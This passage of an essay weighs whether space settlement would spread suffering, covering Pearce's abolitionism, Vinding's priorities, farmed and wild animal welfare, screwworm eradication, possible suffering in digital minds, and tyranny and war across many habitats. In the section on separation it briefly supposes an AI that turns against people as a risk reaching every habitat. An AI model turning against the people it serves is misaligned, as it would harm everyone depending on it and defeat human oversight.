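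On character, Pearce argued in 2007 that higher mood makes people more resilient, while long periods of low mood lead to helplessness. The 2026 restatement adds that people who grow after a trauma do so despite the trauma, and that nobody would have to give up challenge or voluntary hardship. It also claims that people who suffer greatly are on average no wiser or more empathetic, but cites no studies for this. Hyperthymic people are the best evidence for his view, but they may differ from others in more than their mood, and even they have bad days.

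An anonymous academic partly sympathetic to Pearce collects further objections in HedWeb's *Objections to bioethical abolitionism from a non-hedonistic perspective*. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama fears that rulers could use technology that removes suffering to pacify people, as in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Pearce answers that happy people are harder to dominate than depressed ones. The academic partly accepts this but worries that people whose well-being no longer depended on their circumstances might care less about being free. Contented settlers in a habitat might then put up with a bad government that unhappy ones would overthrow.

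The critic proposes a milder aim, "Abolitionism light", which would end unbearable suffering and despair but leave people enough discomfort to motivate them. Most of the objections are much weaker against this version. Nobody needs a life at −1,000 to learn, love or stay free. A habitat where the worst feeling was ordinary grief would satisfy most people who worry about the 100, though a strict negative utilitarian would still object to the grief.

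### Why Vinding would not make the project a priority

Magnus Vinding shares Pearce's aim of minimising suffering, and credits Pearce's work with turning him towards it. He would nevertheless put most resources elsewhere. Vinding, in *Priorities for reducing suffering*, gives four reasons:

- Some studies suggest that people who have suffered become more empathetic. If people are going to edit genes at all, he thinks that strengthening compassion may be more useful at this stage than removing the capacity to suffer.
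- The main obstacle is humanity's lack of will, on which he and Pearce largely agree. More people who care about suffering would help the project more than further technical work.
- Most expected future suffering lies in the worst outcomes, just as most income tax comes from the rich. Futures in which people complete the project a century earlier are not the ones where suffering multiplies out of control.
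- Talk of abolition appeals to a known bias, the tendency to care more about saving 10 people out of 10 than 10 out of 100. It also invites objections that the aim of reducing intense suffering would avoid.

The possible tyranny over the thousand habitats illustrates his point about the worst outcomes. Although it had only a 1 per cent chance, it accounted for almost all the expected suffering. Halving that chance would remove nearly half of the total, while curing the 100 in every habitat would remove only about 1 per cent.

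Pearce's best reply is that a population that could not suffer would have nothing to fear from a tyrant. Vinding considers a similar argument that eradicating smallpox on Earth was plausibly the best way to keep it from spreading into space. He answers that smallpox served no function in the body and was far simpler to remove. A tyrant with the same gene-editing tools could also restore the capacity to suffer, whereas nobody would bring smallpox back by accident.

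Another possible reply is that people are unwilling to act because they think suffering is unavoidable, and that a technical plan would change their minds. Vinding doubts this, because ending factory farming is technically straightforward and most people still pay for it. The shortage of morphine is a similar case. He still ranks advocacy for the project above most other ways a person could spend their time, and his argument is about where a small number of dedicated people should put their effort. It gives builders of habitats no reason to refuse a cure that someone else develops.

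### What medicine could do for the 100

With present methods and enough trained staff, a habitat could prevent almost all the pain of surgery, relieve much of the pain of dying, and successfully treat depression in roughly a third to two-thirds of the people who persist with treatment. Future methods could conceivably include stronger painkillers that mimic the effects of rare mutations, embryos with dozens of safe edits, and a warning signal that replaces pain without feeling bad. No known law of nature rules these out, but the signal exists only as an idea. Nobody has a plausible plan for permanently raising a living adult's usual level of happiness without causing other damage, or for stopping betrayal or the death of a child from hurting without making people care less.

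Suppose that 40 of the 100 are in pain that good palliative care would relieve, 30 are severely depressed, and 30 are miserable for reasons that medicine cannot yet treat. At the lower recovery rate from STAR*D, about 10 of the depressed settlers get better. If treatment raises those 10 and the 40 in pain to +50, a habitat's suffering falls from 100,000 units to 50,000.

Once the doctors have helped 50 people, the habitat's value on the total view rises by only 0.1 per cent, from 49,895,000 to 49,947,500. But the ratio of happiness to suffering doubles to about 1,000 to 1, so someone who gives suffering a weight of 700 would now approve of the habitat rather than reject it. On the bounded view with no limit on suffering, the best number of habitats rises from eight to nine, because each further habitat adds half as much happiness as the one before. On a lexical threshold view in which lives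 at −1,000 cannot be outweighed, the verdict does not change until the doctors have helped the other 50.

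## Can suffering be removed from animals and artificial minds?

Even if doctors cured all 100 of the worst-off settlers, the habitat could still contain a great deal of suffering, because the settlers might keep animals. Humans are a small minority of the creatures that may be able to suffer, and better medicine for people doesn't help the others.

People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for meat, about ten per person and mostly chickens, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Alison Mood and colleagues estimated in 2023 that fish farms killed between 78 and 171 billion fish in 2019. Wild animals are far more numerous. Corey Callaghan and colleagues estimated in 2021 that there were about 50 billion wild birds. In 2018, Yinon Bar-On and colleagues roughly estimated that there were 10¹⁵ fish and 10¹⁸ land arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders,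 or about 120,000 fish and 120 million arthropods per person. Humans would still be a tiny minority if these figures were ten times too high. Which animals can feel matters more than the exact counts. The evidence that they can is strong for mammals and birds, fairly good for fish and much weaker for insects.

### Adding chickens to the sample habitat

The calculations for the sample habitat left out animals for simplicity, so the result doesn't directly apply to a real settlement, where people may well eat meat.

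Suppose each settler eats ten chickens over an 80-year life, about as many land animals as the average person now eats in a year, and each chicken's life is at −0.1. A chicken bred for meat lives about six weeks. If each of those weeks were as bad as a week in the life of the worst-off settlers, the chicken's life would be at about −1.4, so at −0.1 its weeks are only a fourteenth as bad.

| Chickens per settler, over a lifetime | Units of suffering | Happiness per unit of suffering | Value on the total view |
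|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 500 | 49,895,000 |
| 10 | 1,100,000 | 45 | 48,895,000 |
| 100 | 10,100,000 | 5 | 39,895,000 |
| 800 (about today's average) | 80,100,000 | 0.6 | −30,105,000 |

Adding ten chickens per settler lowers the habitat's value on the total view by only 2 per cent but makes its suffering eleven times as great. Someone who gives suffering a weight of 100 would approve of the habitat without the chickens but reject it with them. Curing all 100 people would not change that verdict, because it would remove less than a tenth of the suffering. At about 499 chickens per settler, or just over six a year, the habitat becomes bad even at a weight of 1.

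On some views, adding animals can make the habitat worse even if they are content. Ten million chickens would lower the habitat's average welfare from 49.895 to about 4.4 if each life were at −0.1, and to about 4.6 if each were at +0.1. With a critical level of 10, each contented chicken would subtract 9.9 units, and the habitat would be bad overall. A supporter of the critical-level view could avoid this by setting a lower level for chickens. Another option is to give some animals' welfare less weight. Gottlieb allows that a being's concept of itself, or its memory of past events, might affect how much weight its welfare should have.

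### Whether wild lives contain more suffering than enjoyment

The lives of farmed chickens are easier to judge than those of wild animals. *The importance of wild-animal suffering* (Tomasik, 2015) lists disease, hunger, cold, injury and chronic fear of predators among the harms of life in the wild. Many species also produce far more young than can survive. If a fish lays a million eggs and the population is stable, only about two of the young live to reproduce. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1995) and the philosopher Oscar Horta (2010) argued that such species probably contain more suffering than enjoyment, because most of their members die soon after birth, often painfully.

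Ng supported the conclusion with a model. An animal feels enjoyment when it succeeds and suffering when it fails, and the gap between the two motivates it. Both feelings use energy, so natural selection favours producing a given gap with as little energy as possible. Since failures far outnumber successes, Ng concluded that total suffering was likely to exceed total enjoyment. In 2019 Zach Groff and Ng corrected an error in the model and found that either total could be larger.

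In a simplified version, an animal fails n times for each success, feeling enjoyment E at the success and suffering S at each failure. If the energy a feeling uses rises with the square of its intensity, the total is E² + nS², and a given gap E + S takes the least energy when E = nS. One success then brings as much enjoyment as n failures bring suffering. The balance shifts if energy use rises more slowly or more quickly with intensity, as shown here for n = 100.

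| Cost of a feeling rises with its intensity to the power of | Enjoyment at a success, compared with suffering at one failure | Total suffering, compared with total enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10,000 times as great | one hundredth |
| 2 | 100 times as great | equal |
| 3 | 10 times as great | 10 times as great |

When failure is common, suffering intensely at every failure would use up a lot of an animal's resources, so each failure should hurt less. Whether this offsets the greater number of failures depends on how resource use rises with the intensity of suffering, which nobody has measured. Groff and Ng also found that a higher rate of failure could raise or lower a species' average welfare, and that the balance may lean more towards suffering in species with more intense experiences.

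In their 2023 paper *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, the philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit pointed out that many young animals may die before they can feel anything, that dying may take little time, and that the survivors may have many ordinary pleasures. They did not claim to have shown that wild lives are good. They concluded that people on both sides are relying on intuitions, and will continue to do so until scientists can measure welfare in the wild.

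Horta's argument is weaker if most young animals die before they can feel, but it may still hold. If 99.9 per cent of the fish's million young died as eggs or larvae that could not feel, about 1,000 would still be able to feel, and all but two of those would die young. The argument then depends on whether a short life that ends badly is worse than no life, and nobody knows whether it is for a fish. For people who accept Mogensen's premise that enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of excellent ones, these short lives would need to be only slightly worse than no life for the argument to hold.

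*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* adds that people who agree that pleasure must exceed suffering can still disagree about nature, because they weigh the two differently. One person may think that the pleasure a fish takes in eating makes up for the deaths of most of its siblings, while another may think that nothing makes up for burning alive.

### Whether settlers would farm animals

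An expanded civilisation could reduce animal suffering by leaving animals behind or by changing them. Gottlieb argues that settlers would replace farm animals with cultured meat. This is plausible for cattle, because livestock convert only a small part of the energy in their feed into meat, and fields in a habitat would take up constructed space.

It is weaker for smaller animals. French researchers have studied whether sea bass eggs would survive a journey to the Moon, with the aim of farming fish there, and other scientists have proposed insects as food for space crews. Producing the same amount of food from smaller animals also takes more of them. A cow yields roughly 250 kilograms of meat and a cricket weighs about a gram, so replacing one cow would take about 250,000 crickets. If crickets can suffer, switching to them could increase suffering.

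The cost of cultivated meat has fallen a long way. Friedrich (2026), in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, guesses that the two half-nuggets he and a friend ate in 2016 cost about $15,000 in total. In March 2025 he attended a five-course dinner of cultivated meatballs and salmon for more than 60 people. Friedrich advocates for the industry, but sales support his point about cost. VegNews' *You Can Now Order $19 Lab-Grown Korean Fried Chicken Starting This Week* reports that cultivated chicken from Upside Foods is on eight American menus, for as little as $12. Chakraborty (2026), in *Aleph Farms to launch cultivated steak in Singapore after regulatory approval*, reports that Aleph Farms plans to reach restaurants in Singapore in 2027.

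Lab-grown meat production is still tiny. Upside says it can make a million pounds of chicken a year, while American farms produce about 47 billion. According to The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026), investment has dried up because of high costs, slow regulation, sceptical consumers and difficulty in scaling up.

Governments can also keep a good, cheap substitute off the market. Florida has banned cultivated meat, and a federal appeals court upheld the ban (Protein Report, *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge*, 2026). A habitat's government could protect its livestock farmers in the same way, but a new habitat has none until someone brings animals, so avoiding livestock there should be easier than giving it up on Earth. Settlers could also eat plants.

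### Terraforming and seeded life

Settlers might take wild animals with them on purpose. Terraforming means changing a planet's atmosphere, chemistry and climate so that life from Earth can survive there, beginning with hardy microbes and moving on to plants and perhaps animals. Tomasik thinks terraforming would take thousands to hundreds of thousands of years, if it is possible at all, and would greatly increase wild-animal suffering. Mars has about as much surface as Earth has dry land. If a terraformed Mars had arthropods at the same density as Earth's land, they would outnumber the billion people in a thousand sample habitats by a billion to one.

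People could also spread life without settling anywhere. Directed panspermia would deliberately send microbes to other planets, where they might evolve into animals over billions of years. Tomasik (2014) discusses several of its supporters in *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*. The chemist Michael Mautner wants to maximise the amount of life in the galaxy, measured in kilograms of living matter multiplied by the years it lasts. The physicist Claudius Gros, who proposed sending microbes to distant planets, thinks life is beautiful and deserves a chance to flourish. Tomasik replies to Mautner that organisms' striving to survive and reproduce does not show that people ought to help them.

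Humans could expand into space without taking large wild animals with them. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *wild animal welfare in the far future* argues that people will probably build O'Neill cylinders instead of terraforming planets, because cylinders are easier to make, and so will spread few wild vertebrates. A cylinder's designers could choose which large species to include, if any, but would have less control over the small creatures in its soil.

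*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* gives two reasons to expect life seeded beyond Earth to suffer. Wild animals on Earth, the only example we have, suffer a great deal. Pain also effectively steers animals away from injury, illness and predators, so natural selection would probably produce it again even if the creatures looked nothing like ours. The second reason makes it likely that some suffering would evolve, but it does not show that suffering would predominate, because in Groff and Ng's corrected model frequent pain can become mild enough for enjoyment to exceed it.

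A stronger argument in the same paper does not depend on whether wild animals' lives are good or bad overall. Life established on a planet could survive for a very long time, and probably nobody could remove it. A civilisation that waited could still seed the planet later, once it knew more about animal welfare. Even if wild lives turned out to be good, little would be lost by waiting, because the delay would be short compared with how long life could last there. Bostrom gave the same reason about delays in settling galaxies that will last for billions of years.

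Defenders of seeding life sometimes answer with what the paper calls the logger argument. They say that if it is wrong to create wild animals because they suffer, it must be right to kill those already on Earth or cut down the forests they live in. Since that is plainly wrong, they conclude that wild animals' suffering can't be a reason against creating more of them.

The paper's reply compares wild animals to orphans. One can think it wrong to conceive a child one intends to abandon without thinking anyone should kill orphans. Creatures that already exist usually try to avoid death, and wiping them out might also damage people's own values. This is a good reply for anyone who accepts moral limits on killing. It helps less for people who judge only by outcomes and think wild lives are bad on balance, because on their view a world with fewer wild animals would be better, other things being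 equal. They can still say the evidence is too poor to justify an irreversible step, whether that is destroying wildlife on Earth or seeding Mars.

### Changing animals instead of leaving them behind

If people insist on eating meat from animals, they could try to breed animals that suffer less. In *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (2009), the philosopher Adam Shriver proposed this for factory farms because decades of moral argument had not ended them. He drew on research that separates the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness. Mice without the gene P311, for example, pull their paws away from heat as other mice do, but do not learn to avoid a place where they have been in pain.

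The proposal resembles Pearce's plan to keep pain's warning signal and remove its awfulness, and farm animals may be easier cases than people because keepers can inspect them for injuries. But the mouse results do not show that the animals feel no distress, and an animal that felt no pain could still be frightened, bored or frustrated in a crowded shed. Many people also find the idea repugnant. Paul Thompson, a philosopher of agriculture, discussed hens bred to be blind, which seem to cope better with crowding than hens that can see. He noted that most people still think it wrong to breed birds to suit the shed.

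Wild animals are harder to change because nobody controls their breeding. A gene drive could partly solve this problem, because it passes from a parent to nearly all of its offspring, while an ordinary gene passes to about half. One type of gene drive carries instructions for cutting the matching chromosome at the same place, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it.

If a perfect gene drive starts on 1 per cent of chromosomes and does its carriers no harm, the share of chromosomes without it squares each generation, from 0.99 to 0.99² to 0.99⁴. After nine generations it is 0.99⁵¹², or about 0.6 per cent. A harmless ordinary gene would, on average, still be on 1 per cent of chromosomes.

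Pearce has suggested using gene drives to spread variants that lower pain through wild species. Nobody has done this, and there are serious obstacles. Children who cannot feel pain survive because adults watch over them, but a young mouse would have no such help. If the change made mice die sooner, natural selection would favour any mutation that stopped the drive from working. Lower pain would also leave the number of young unchanged, so most would still starve or be eaten. Preventing those deaths would require animals to have fewer offspring, because otherwise the survivors would soon run out of food.

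### The screwworm

The best-tested use of genetics to reduce animal suffering targets the New World screwworm, a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, including people. The larvae eat living flesh, and a severe infestation can kill within two weeks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026), up to 100 per cent of newborn animals can have infested navels where the fly is abundant.

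From the 1950s, American scientists fought the fly by rearing it in vast numbers, sterilising it with radiation and dropping it from aircraft. Wild females generally mate only once, so one that mates with a sterile male has no offspring.

Suppose an area has a million wild males and the population would normally grow fivefold in each generation. If planes release nine million sterile males that compete equally well, only one female in ten finds a fertile mate, and the next generation has 500,000 males. Another release of the same size outnumbers them 18 to 1, and with repeated releases the number of wild males falls to about 132,000, then 9,500, then 50, and then none. With only three million sterile males, one female in four finds a fertile mate, and the population grows by a quarter. The method therefore eliminates the population only if enough sterile males are released.

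The United States declared itself free of the screwworm in 1966, except for Texas, which followed in 1982. With their neighbours' help, the Americans then pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America to the Darién Gap in eastern Panama. A barrier of sterile flies held it there until 2023. Nobody has established why the barrier failed, but the Congressional Research Service mentions that the number of cattle in the area doubled and that the sterile flies may have declined in quality. The screwworm reached southern Mexico in late 2024. Mexico and Central America have since reported about 185,000 cases in animals and more than 2,000 in people.

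On 3 June 2026 the US Department of Agriculture confirmed a case of New World screwworm in a calf in Texas. The American total was 45 on 10 August and 116 by early November, after rising nearly 55 per cent in a week, according to Gibbs (2026) in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*. A few days later, Kite (2026) gave a figure of 128 across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona in *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations*. At the end of November the fly was still spreading and sterile flies were in short supply, according to Davies (2026) in *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest*.

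Sterile flies are scarce partly because the earlier campaign succeeded. According to KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight*, the United States released 500 million a week in the 1960s and 1970s, then closed the plants once the threat had passed. By 2026 the plant in Panama was making about 100 million a week. A plant in Mexico opened in June, and one in Texas is under construction. Cases can multiply quickly while production catches up. US cases rose from 473 in 1971 to nearly 100,000 in 1972.

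Even when the method works, people have to keep paying for the barrier for as long as the fly survives in South America. In *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Science, 2025), Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues asked whether it would be right to make the species extinct. They described a modified strain whose female larvae need the antibiotic tetracycline to mature. Breeders could use it to raise only males, which need less radiation and so stay fitter. Releasing these males without sterilising them would pass the female-killing trait to their offspring, and adding a gene drive would spread it further.

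The case for making the screwworm extinct is that the fly causes painful deaths, its infections are hard to treat, and local eradication does not last. The case against is that a species may have value in itself, and that the screwworm might help to feed predators or keep deer numbers down. The group found little evidence that the fly is ecologically vital, and its removal from North and Central America had no known serious effects. Most of the group supported ending the species. The Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species* later stressed that the reasons for extinction must be very powerful and that economic interest alone would not be enough.

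The same group would not accept any real risk of wiping out house mice or rats, although these animals threaten rare birds on islands. They also noted that people can eliminate the malaria parasite without eliminating the mosquitoes that carry it. If even a flesh-eating fly is a difficult case, few people will agree to remove predators or ordinary parasites to spare wild animals. The effect on total suffering is also uncertain, because a deer that escapes the screwworm may live well for years or starve in a crowded herd. Designers of a new habitat have a much easier choice, because they can leave the screwworm on Earth.

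### Artificial minds

Tomasik expects digital minds to become the most numerous kind of mind in an expanded civilisation, because machines can go where keeping bodies alive is expensive. People might create some of these minds to do work and others for entertainment or research. Tomasik imagines virtual wildernesses whose animals have lifelike digital brains and suffer when predators catch them.

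We don't know whether artificial minds could suffer. Gottlieb holds that only conscious beings have welfare, and lists artificial intelligences and very simple organisms among the unclear cases. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues assessed AI systems against scientific theories of consciousness. They concluded that no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the theories' criteria. They assumed that the right computation is enough for consciousness, which many philosophers dispute. Even a conscious machine might feel nothing unpleasant.

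Changing an animal's capacity for pain means altering genes that also do other jobs, in a body that relies on pain for protection. The designer of an artificial mind could in principle leave suffering out from the start, test the result before making copies, and correct every copy at once. But the designer would need to know which processes produce suffering, and nobody does. Behaviour is also a poor guide, because a machine could imitate distress without feeling it, or feel distress but have been trained not to complain.

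Copying a mind would multiply any mistake. If a habitat's computers ran 50 million copies of a mind whose life is at −1, the copies would cancel all the value that the sample habitat has on the total view, and the settlers might never find out.

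## Keeping suffering out of many separate habitats

Suppose a thousand habitats open with all their billion inhabitants at +50 and no animals or machines in distress. People would still have to keep suffering out for centuries. Doctors can lose skills, parents can reject treatments, and a new ruler may find cruelty useful. Every extra habitat is another place where these failures can happen, and if the habitats share no government, nobody outside a habitat has the authority to correct them.

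### The odds across a thousand habitats

Suppose there are 1,000 habitats, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of turning cruel, meaning that its rulers reduce everyone inside to −1,000. If events in one habitat do not change the odds in another, the chance that all of them stay decent for a century is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The chance that at least one turns cruel is 63 per cent over one century and more than 99.99 per cent over ten. Reducing the one-century chance to 1 per cent would require cutting each habitat's risk to about 1 in 100,000.

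The requirement is much stricter if the aim is that nobody has a terrible life. For an even chance that none of a billion people has a life that bad, the risk per person must be below about 7 in 10 billion, because (1 − 0.0000000007)^1,000,000,000 is roughly one half. Modern anaesthesia is very reliable, yet in the British and Irish audit, patients reported waking during surgery at about 76,000 times that rate.

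Both sums change if the habitats share causes of trouble. A cruel doctrine could spread by radio, or every habitat could depend on the same faulty software. The table keeps each habitat's risk at 1 in 1,000 and varies the share of that risk that comes from a single cause affecting all habitats at once.

| Source of the risk | Chance that at least one turns cruel | Chance that all do | Expected number |
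|---|---|---|---|
| Separate causes only | 63% | practically zero | 1 |
| Half separate, half shared | 39% | 0.05% | 1 |
| One shared cause | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |

On the total view the three rows are equally bad, because each has an expected one billion units of suffering and about 50 billion of happiness. Someone with the lexical threshold view, on which one such life outweighs any amount of happiness, would much prefer the shared risk, because it leaves a 99.9 per cent chance that nobody suffers. Someone who most fears a disaster that spares no one would prefer separate risks.

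How long a cruel regime lasts also matters. At these odds a habitat has, on average, 1,000 good centuries before it turns cruel. If everyone is at +50 in the good centuries and −1,000 in the bad ones, the suffering cancels the happiness when the regime lasts 50 centuries. If suffering has a weight of 10, five centuries is enough, and at a weight of 100 it takes 50 years. North Korea's government has already lasted longer than that. Real tyrannies leave many people with lives worth living, so −1,000 for everyone is an extreme assumption. Even so, halving how long cruelty lasts reduces total suffering as much as halving how often it starts, so helping people escape or overthrow a bad regime can do as much good as preventing one.

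### Torres's argument that settlement leads to war

Phil Torres argued in 2018, in the journal *Futures* and more briefly in Nautilus, that settlers would do terrible things to each other as well as to their own people. The argument has four steps:

1. Settlers will diverge. Different environments will produce new species, and people who redesign their own bodies and brains will speed this up. Languages, religions and politics will diverge too, until some peoples doubt that others are even conscious.
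2. Peoples who cannot read each other's intentions will arm themselves. Each will see the other's defences as preparation for an attack, even if both want peace. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma.
3. No common authority can stop the spiral. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, thought people escaped constant fear of violence by submitting to a powerful state, which he called Leviathan. But a message from Earth takes about 20 years to reach the planet Gliese 581 d, and a ship at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80.
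4. Deterrence will fail. With perhaps billions of species, a victim may not know who attacked. Weapons such as redirected asteroids could make a first strike decisive, so even a peaceful people might attack out of fear.

Torres concluded that the longer we delay settling space, the better. In Torres's view, the tendency of democracies and trading partners to keep the peace would not help much, since distant colonies might not be democratic or trade with each other. The philosopher John Danaher reconstructs the argument in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) and points out that these steps show at most that people could not rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. He thinks isolated colonies with nothing to compete for would have less reason to fight than people crowded together on Earth.

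### Ćirković's reply

The fullest reply to Torres is Ćirković's (2019) *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He agrees that settlers will diverge but disputes nearly everything Torres infers from this.

Ćirković argues that motives such as aggression, territoriality and favouring one's kin are products of natural selection. Beings who design their own minds would leave these motives behind, he says, so a theory of human quarrels would not apply to such beings. This is his weakest reply, because the security dilemma doesn't require inherited aggression, only two parties who can hurt each other and cannot be sure of each other's plans. He allows that incompatible goals and ideologies could still cause conflict, but says that Torres has to show they would lead to war.

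Ćirković's argument about weapons is stronger. Torres wrote of weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would require converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy, and would take at least tens of millions of years. But a war could cause immense suffering without destroying a galaxy, and Ćirković accepted in 2022 that people could use much smaller weapons in a conflict between planets or stars.

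He accuses Torres of treating settlements at all distances alike. Signals cross the solar system in minutes or hours. They take years or decades between neighbouring stars, which he compares to the delays in ancient empires, and millennia only across a galaxy or beyond. A Martian colony would not become an alien species at war with Earth merely because Mars is far away.

He thinks war would rarely be worthwhile, even between stars. The defenders of a star system would have better information and supplies, and could destroy whatever the invaders came to take. Billions of undefended stars would be easier targets, and anyone who wanted to spread an ideology could do it with less effort by radio. This is a good argument against wars of conquest, but a weaker one against Torres's fourth step, in which the attacker wants only to remove a threat. Torres also claims that defensive weapons have often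 lagged behind offensive ones, while Ćirković expects defenders to have an overwhelming advantage. Nobody has fought such a war, so there is little evidence for either claim.

Ćirković's most serious objection is that Torres's argument implies that diversity itself is bad. He argues that technology will make people on Earth more diverse too, and that enemies on one planet can reach each other far more easily. If diversity leads to war, someone would have to suppress it here as well. He adds that the worst atrocities, such as the Holocaust and Stalin's purges, came from attempts to impose uniformity. He also warns that if humans stay at home, aliens may settle the stars instead, and that if Torres is right about war, humans confined to Earth would be easy to attack. Torres explicitly assumes that no such aliens exist.

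If Ćirković is right, catastrophic war between distant stars is much less likely, but cruelty inside a habitat is harder to stop. Star systems would be nearly impossible to invade, including any ruled by a torturer. Neighbours light-years away would have little to fear from that ruler, but almost no way to rescue the victims.

### Dangers closer to home

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, is concerned mainly with the solar system, where settlers would be close enough to fight. In *Dark Skies* (2020) he expects six dangers: new opportunities for war, the use of asteroid-deflection technology to aim asteroids at Earth, weaker restraints on dangerous technologies, totalitarian government, peoples who become alien to one another, and hazards nobody has yet foreseen.

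Gottlieb answers that each danger must be compared with the risks people would face anyway. Stations spread across the solar system could reach more asteroids sooner than rockets launched only from Earth, so settlement might reduce the total risk of an impact even if it made deliberate ones possible. People will also modify their bodies whether or not they leave Earth. Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, accepts that war and totalitarian rule are serious risks but argues that people could mitigate them.

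Marko Kovic worries about accidents as well as war. In his example, 10 billion people live on Earth about as well as people do today, 2 billion live on Venus with chronic breathing problems after a failed attempt to change the planet's atmosphere, and 500,000 live on Mars, where radiation leaves them even worse off. Gottlieb replies that if the lives on Venus and Mars are still worth living, most theories will rank this future above one in which only Earth is inhabited. That is correct, but the lives of the people at −1,000 in the sample habitat are not worth living. In *Risks of space colonization* (2021), Kovic concludes that governments should start building institutions for space now, and notes that they have made almost no progress on this in recent decades.

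### How far a government can reach

Kevin Kohler, whose work Gottlieb uses, tried to estimate how large a state can be in terms of travel time. He suggests, based on the history of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can function if messages take no more than about three months to travel one way and an army with its supplies takes no more than about six.

| | Message, one way | Ship, one way | Within Kohler's limits? |
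|---|---|---|---|
| A habitat near the Moon | about a second | days | Yes |
| Mars | minutes | four to nine months | Yes for messages, borderline for ships |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun | 4.2 years | about 17 years at a quarter of light speed | No |

Gottlieb places Mars well inside the limits, citing a probe that flew past it after 128 days, though launch windows come only about every 26 months. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, is far outside them. Even a ship with an imagined drive that reached one and a half times the speed of light would take nearly three years to get there. Kohler's figures are rough and come from only a few empires, but a message to Proxima Centauri would take about seventeen times as long as the limit for messages, so the conclusion would hold even if the figures were far off. Kohler's figures also count against Ćirković's comparison of interstellar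 delays with those of ancient empires, since those empires worked with delays of months.

So a thousand habitats in the solar system could share a government if their people wanted one, but habitats around different stars could not. Caleb Peppiatt makes a similar distinction in his suffering-focused book *The Case Against The Stars* (2026). He objects above all to starting irreversible processes, such as founding independent colonies that can found further colonies, and thinks people may be able to govern settlement within the solar system more reliably.

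### What separation protects

Having many independent habitats makes it likely that at least one is cruel, but very unlikely that a disaster strikes them all. If a plague or an asteroid has a 1 per cent chance per century of killing everyone in a given place, the chance that this happens in both of two independent places is 1 in 10,000, and in all of three it is 1 in a million. Gottlieb takes this as the main moral case for settlement. But if there is also a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster that reaches everyone, such as an AI that turns against people, adding habitats cannot bring the total risk below 0.1 per cent.

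Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that the shared part of the risk could grow with the number of settlements. Some technologies, such as self-copying machines, might let one group destroy a whole galactic civilisation. If many thousands of independent groups each had a tiny chance of using one, somebody eventually would. A reply to the post objects that settlements moving apart at close to light speed could not all be destroyed, since nothing could catch up with them. Harm from cruel governments grows in proportion to their number, because each harms its own people, whereas a single use of a galaxy-wide weapon would be enough to destroy the whole civilisation.

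*Space settlement and the time of perils* suggests that some civilisations might survive a hostile AI by cutting off communication with other worlds, and that only a minority need to survive for the future to be large. But if nobody can contact a habitat, nobody outside would learn about a famine or a torture chamber there.

The other benefit of separate habitats is that people can leave. Someone persecuted in one habitat could move to another, and rulers who wanted to keep their engineers and doctors would have a reason to treat them well. This works only if the ships run, another habitat will take the refugees, and the rulers let them go. The trip would take days near the Moon and months from Mars. From a habitat around another star, it might take longer than a lifetime.

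### Tyranny inside a closed habitat

On Earth, people can sometimes escape a tyrant by walking across a border, but leaving a space habitat requires an airlock, a ship and fuel. Whoever runs the habitat may control all three, along with the air. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell, who has written for years about liberty in space settlements, argues that the lethal environment would force settlers to accept strict safety rules and depend heavily on one another, and that this dependence would give aspiring tyrants a means of control.

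Waller (2024), in *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance*, expects Western-style democracy to be unusual and hard to achieve beyond Earth, because leaving would be difficult and survival would require rigid organisation. Bleddyn Bowen, criticising Deudney, calls it somewhat superficial to think that authoritarian states run space programmes better than democracies, given what democracies have achieved in space. That is fair about building rockets, but we can infer little from it about how a million people would live together in a sealed habitat.

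Gottlieb doubts that lost liberties would amount to a suffering catastrophe. He argues that many freedoms depend on circumstances and that settlers should not measure theirs against life on Earth. This is convincing for a ban on smoking or a compulsory drill, which people could accept as sensible. It is much less convincing for rulers who can suffocate a district that goes on strike, because people can suffer under such rulers without sharing Earth's idea of freedom.

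In a small outpost with one air plant, a few people could hold everyone hostage by controlling it. O'Neill's larger habitats could have dozens of air plants under separate control, so a ruler who wanted to use air as a weapon would have to seize them all. Rulers also depend on the technicians who keep the plants running.

### Whether prevention would need an oppressive power

If separate habitats cannot be trusted to stay decent, a joint government could oversee them. Suppose it cuts each of a thousand habitats' chance of turning cruel from 1 in 1,000 per century to 1 in 10,000. The expected number of cruel habitats falls from 1 to 0.1, and the chance that at least one turns cruel falls from 63 to about 10 per cent. But a government that can overrule every habitat could itself turn cruel, and then all thousand would suffer. If the chance of that is q per century, the expected number becomes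 0.1 + 1,000q, so the joint government reduces it only if q is below 0.0009.

A government over a billion people would therefore have to be slightly less likely to turn cruel than a single ordinary habitat would be without it. Its tyranny would probably last longer than a single habitat's, because no free neighbours would remain to shelter refugees or help a rebellion, so the chance would have to be lower still. If it lasted ten times as long, q would have to be below about 1 in 11,000.

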